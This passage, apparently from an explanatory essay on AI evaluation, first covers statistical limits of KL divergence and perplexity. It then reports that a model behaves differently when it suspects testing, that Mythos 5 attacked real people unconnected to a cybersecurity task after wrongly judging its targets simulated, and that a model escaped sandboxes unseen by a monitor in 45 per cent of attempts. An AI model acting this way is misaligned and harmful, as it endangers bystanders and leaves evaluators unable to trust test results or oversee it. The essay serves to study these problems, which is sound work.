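Language-model developers more often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average of $\ln(q^*(x)/q(x))$ over documents from $q^*$. Aiyer and colleagues prove that it isn't evaluable for any factor $c$. Their construction has three possible documents and two models that both produce the first document almost always. One model produces the second document with probability $\eta$ and the third with probability $\eta e^{-M}$, and the other has these two probabilities reversed. One of the models is exactly right,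 so its divergence is 0, while the other's is about $\eta M$. If $\eta$ is one in a million and $M$ is 10 million, the wrong model's divergence is about 10. But a sample of 10,000 documents has a 99 per cent chance of containing only the first document, which gives no evidence about which model is right.

The proof depends on letting models assign arbitrarily small probabilities. If both models give every document a probability above some known minimum, the logarithm is bounded, and the average of $-\ln q(x)$ over a large enough sample ranks them correctly. But for long documents, that minimum may be so small that the required sample is impractically large.

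Capping the penalty doesn't always solve the problem. One proposed measure is the share of true documents that the model produces at most $1/N$ times as often as they occur. Let $N = 2$, and suppose a model produces some document 45 per cent of the time. If the document's true frequency is 90 per cent, the measure is 0.9. If it is 89.9 per cent, the document falls short of the cut-off and the measure is 0. Telling the two frequencies apart would take on the order of a million samples, and a smaller difference would take even more.

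*Perplexity*, a standard score for language models, ranks them by average log loss, the average of $-\ln q(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the probability a model gives document $x$. Even with unlimited data, it can rank the wrong model first if the goal is a small total variation distance from the true distribution. Suppose one model is almost perfect but gives one document in a thousand a probability $e^{1000}$ times too small. Its average log loss is about 1 above the minimum, and its total variation distance is 0.001. A second model produces gibberish half the time and is perfect otherwise. Its average log loss is only 0.69 above the minimum, so perplexity ranks it first, even though its total variation distance is 0.5. Aiyer and colleagues show that such reversals disappear if one of the candidates is known to give every document nearly the right probability.

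### Models that may recognise a test

The special context in Srivastava's argument could be the absence of a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines new AI models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports one such examination, of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended.

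To see what this figure implies about deployment, let $a_{\text{test}}$ and $a_{\text{dep}}$ be the shares of test and deployment cases in which the model considers that it may be in a test. Let $f_1$ be its failure rate in those cases and $f_0$ its failure rate in all others. If these two rates are the same in testing and deployment, then

$$L_{\text{dep}} - L_{\text{test}} = (a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{dep}})(f_0 - f_1).$$

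AISI's result gives only $a_{\text{test}} = 0.96$. Suppose the model considers that it may be in a test in 10 per cent of deployment cases. Suppose also that it fails in 0.1 per cent of cases when it considers this and 5 per cent when it doesn't. Its error is then about 0.3 per cent in testing and 4.5 per cent in deployment. The two errors are equal if the model behaves the same either way, or if it considers the possibility as often in deployment as in testing. If suspecting a test makes it more reckless, for instance because it thinks nobody can get hurt, its error may be lower in deployment.

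The remaining 4 per cent of cases, about 40 in 1,000 tests, give some information about $f_0$. If the model never fails in these tests, the evaluator can certify a failure rate of at most 0.3 per cent for cases like the tests as a whole, but only 7.2 per cent for cases the model doesn't classify as tests. Even the 7.2 per cent bound applies to deployment only if those 40 cases resemble deployment cases, and they may be unusual in other ways. The model may also have classified some of them as tests without its output showing this.

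cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates awareness of a test from *evaluation invariance*, which means behaving the same whether or not one believes there is a test. Anthropic had reported that in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. This is evidence that awareness affects behaviour. But cheema points out that Anthropic's report says little or nothing about how large the effect is, or whether it makes the model behave better or worse. Without those two facts, nobody can correct the measured failure rate.

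A model can also be wrong about being in a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated, and it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed that nothing was real.

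Good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model behaves well only when it suspects a test. If it suspects every test, it will have a perfect record either way, and the chance is still 10 per cent after a million tests. Kaur similarly argues that if the model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is in a test, all the results together can provide no more information than that strategy does.

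Developers can get direct evidence by checking a random sample of the model's real work. The failure rate in the sample then estimates the model's overall failure rate, as long as the checker recognises failures. Developers increasingly use a second AI model as the checker, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties these checks depend on are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, researchers told models to break out of simulated restricted environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Because the models were told to escape,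 these figures don't show how often a monitor would miss failures in ordinary use, which an evaluator needs to know to correct the measured failure rate. For example, if a monitor misses 45 per cent of failures and raises no false alarms, a measured failure rate of 1.1 per cent means a true rate of 2 per cent.
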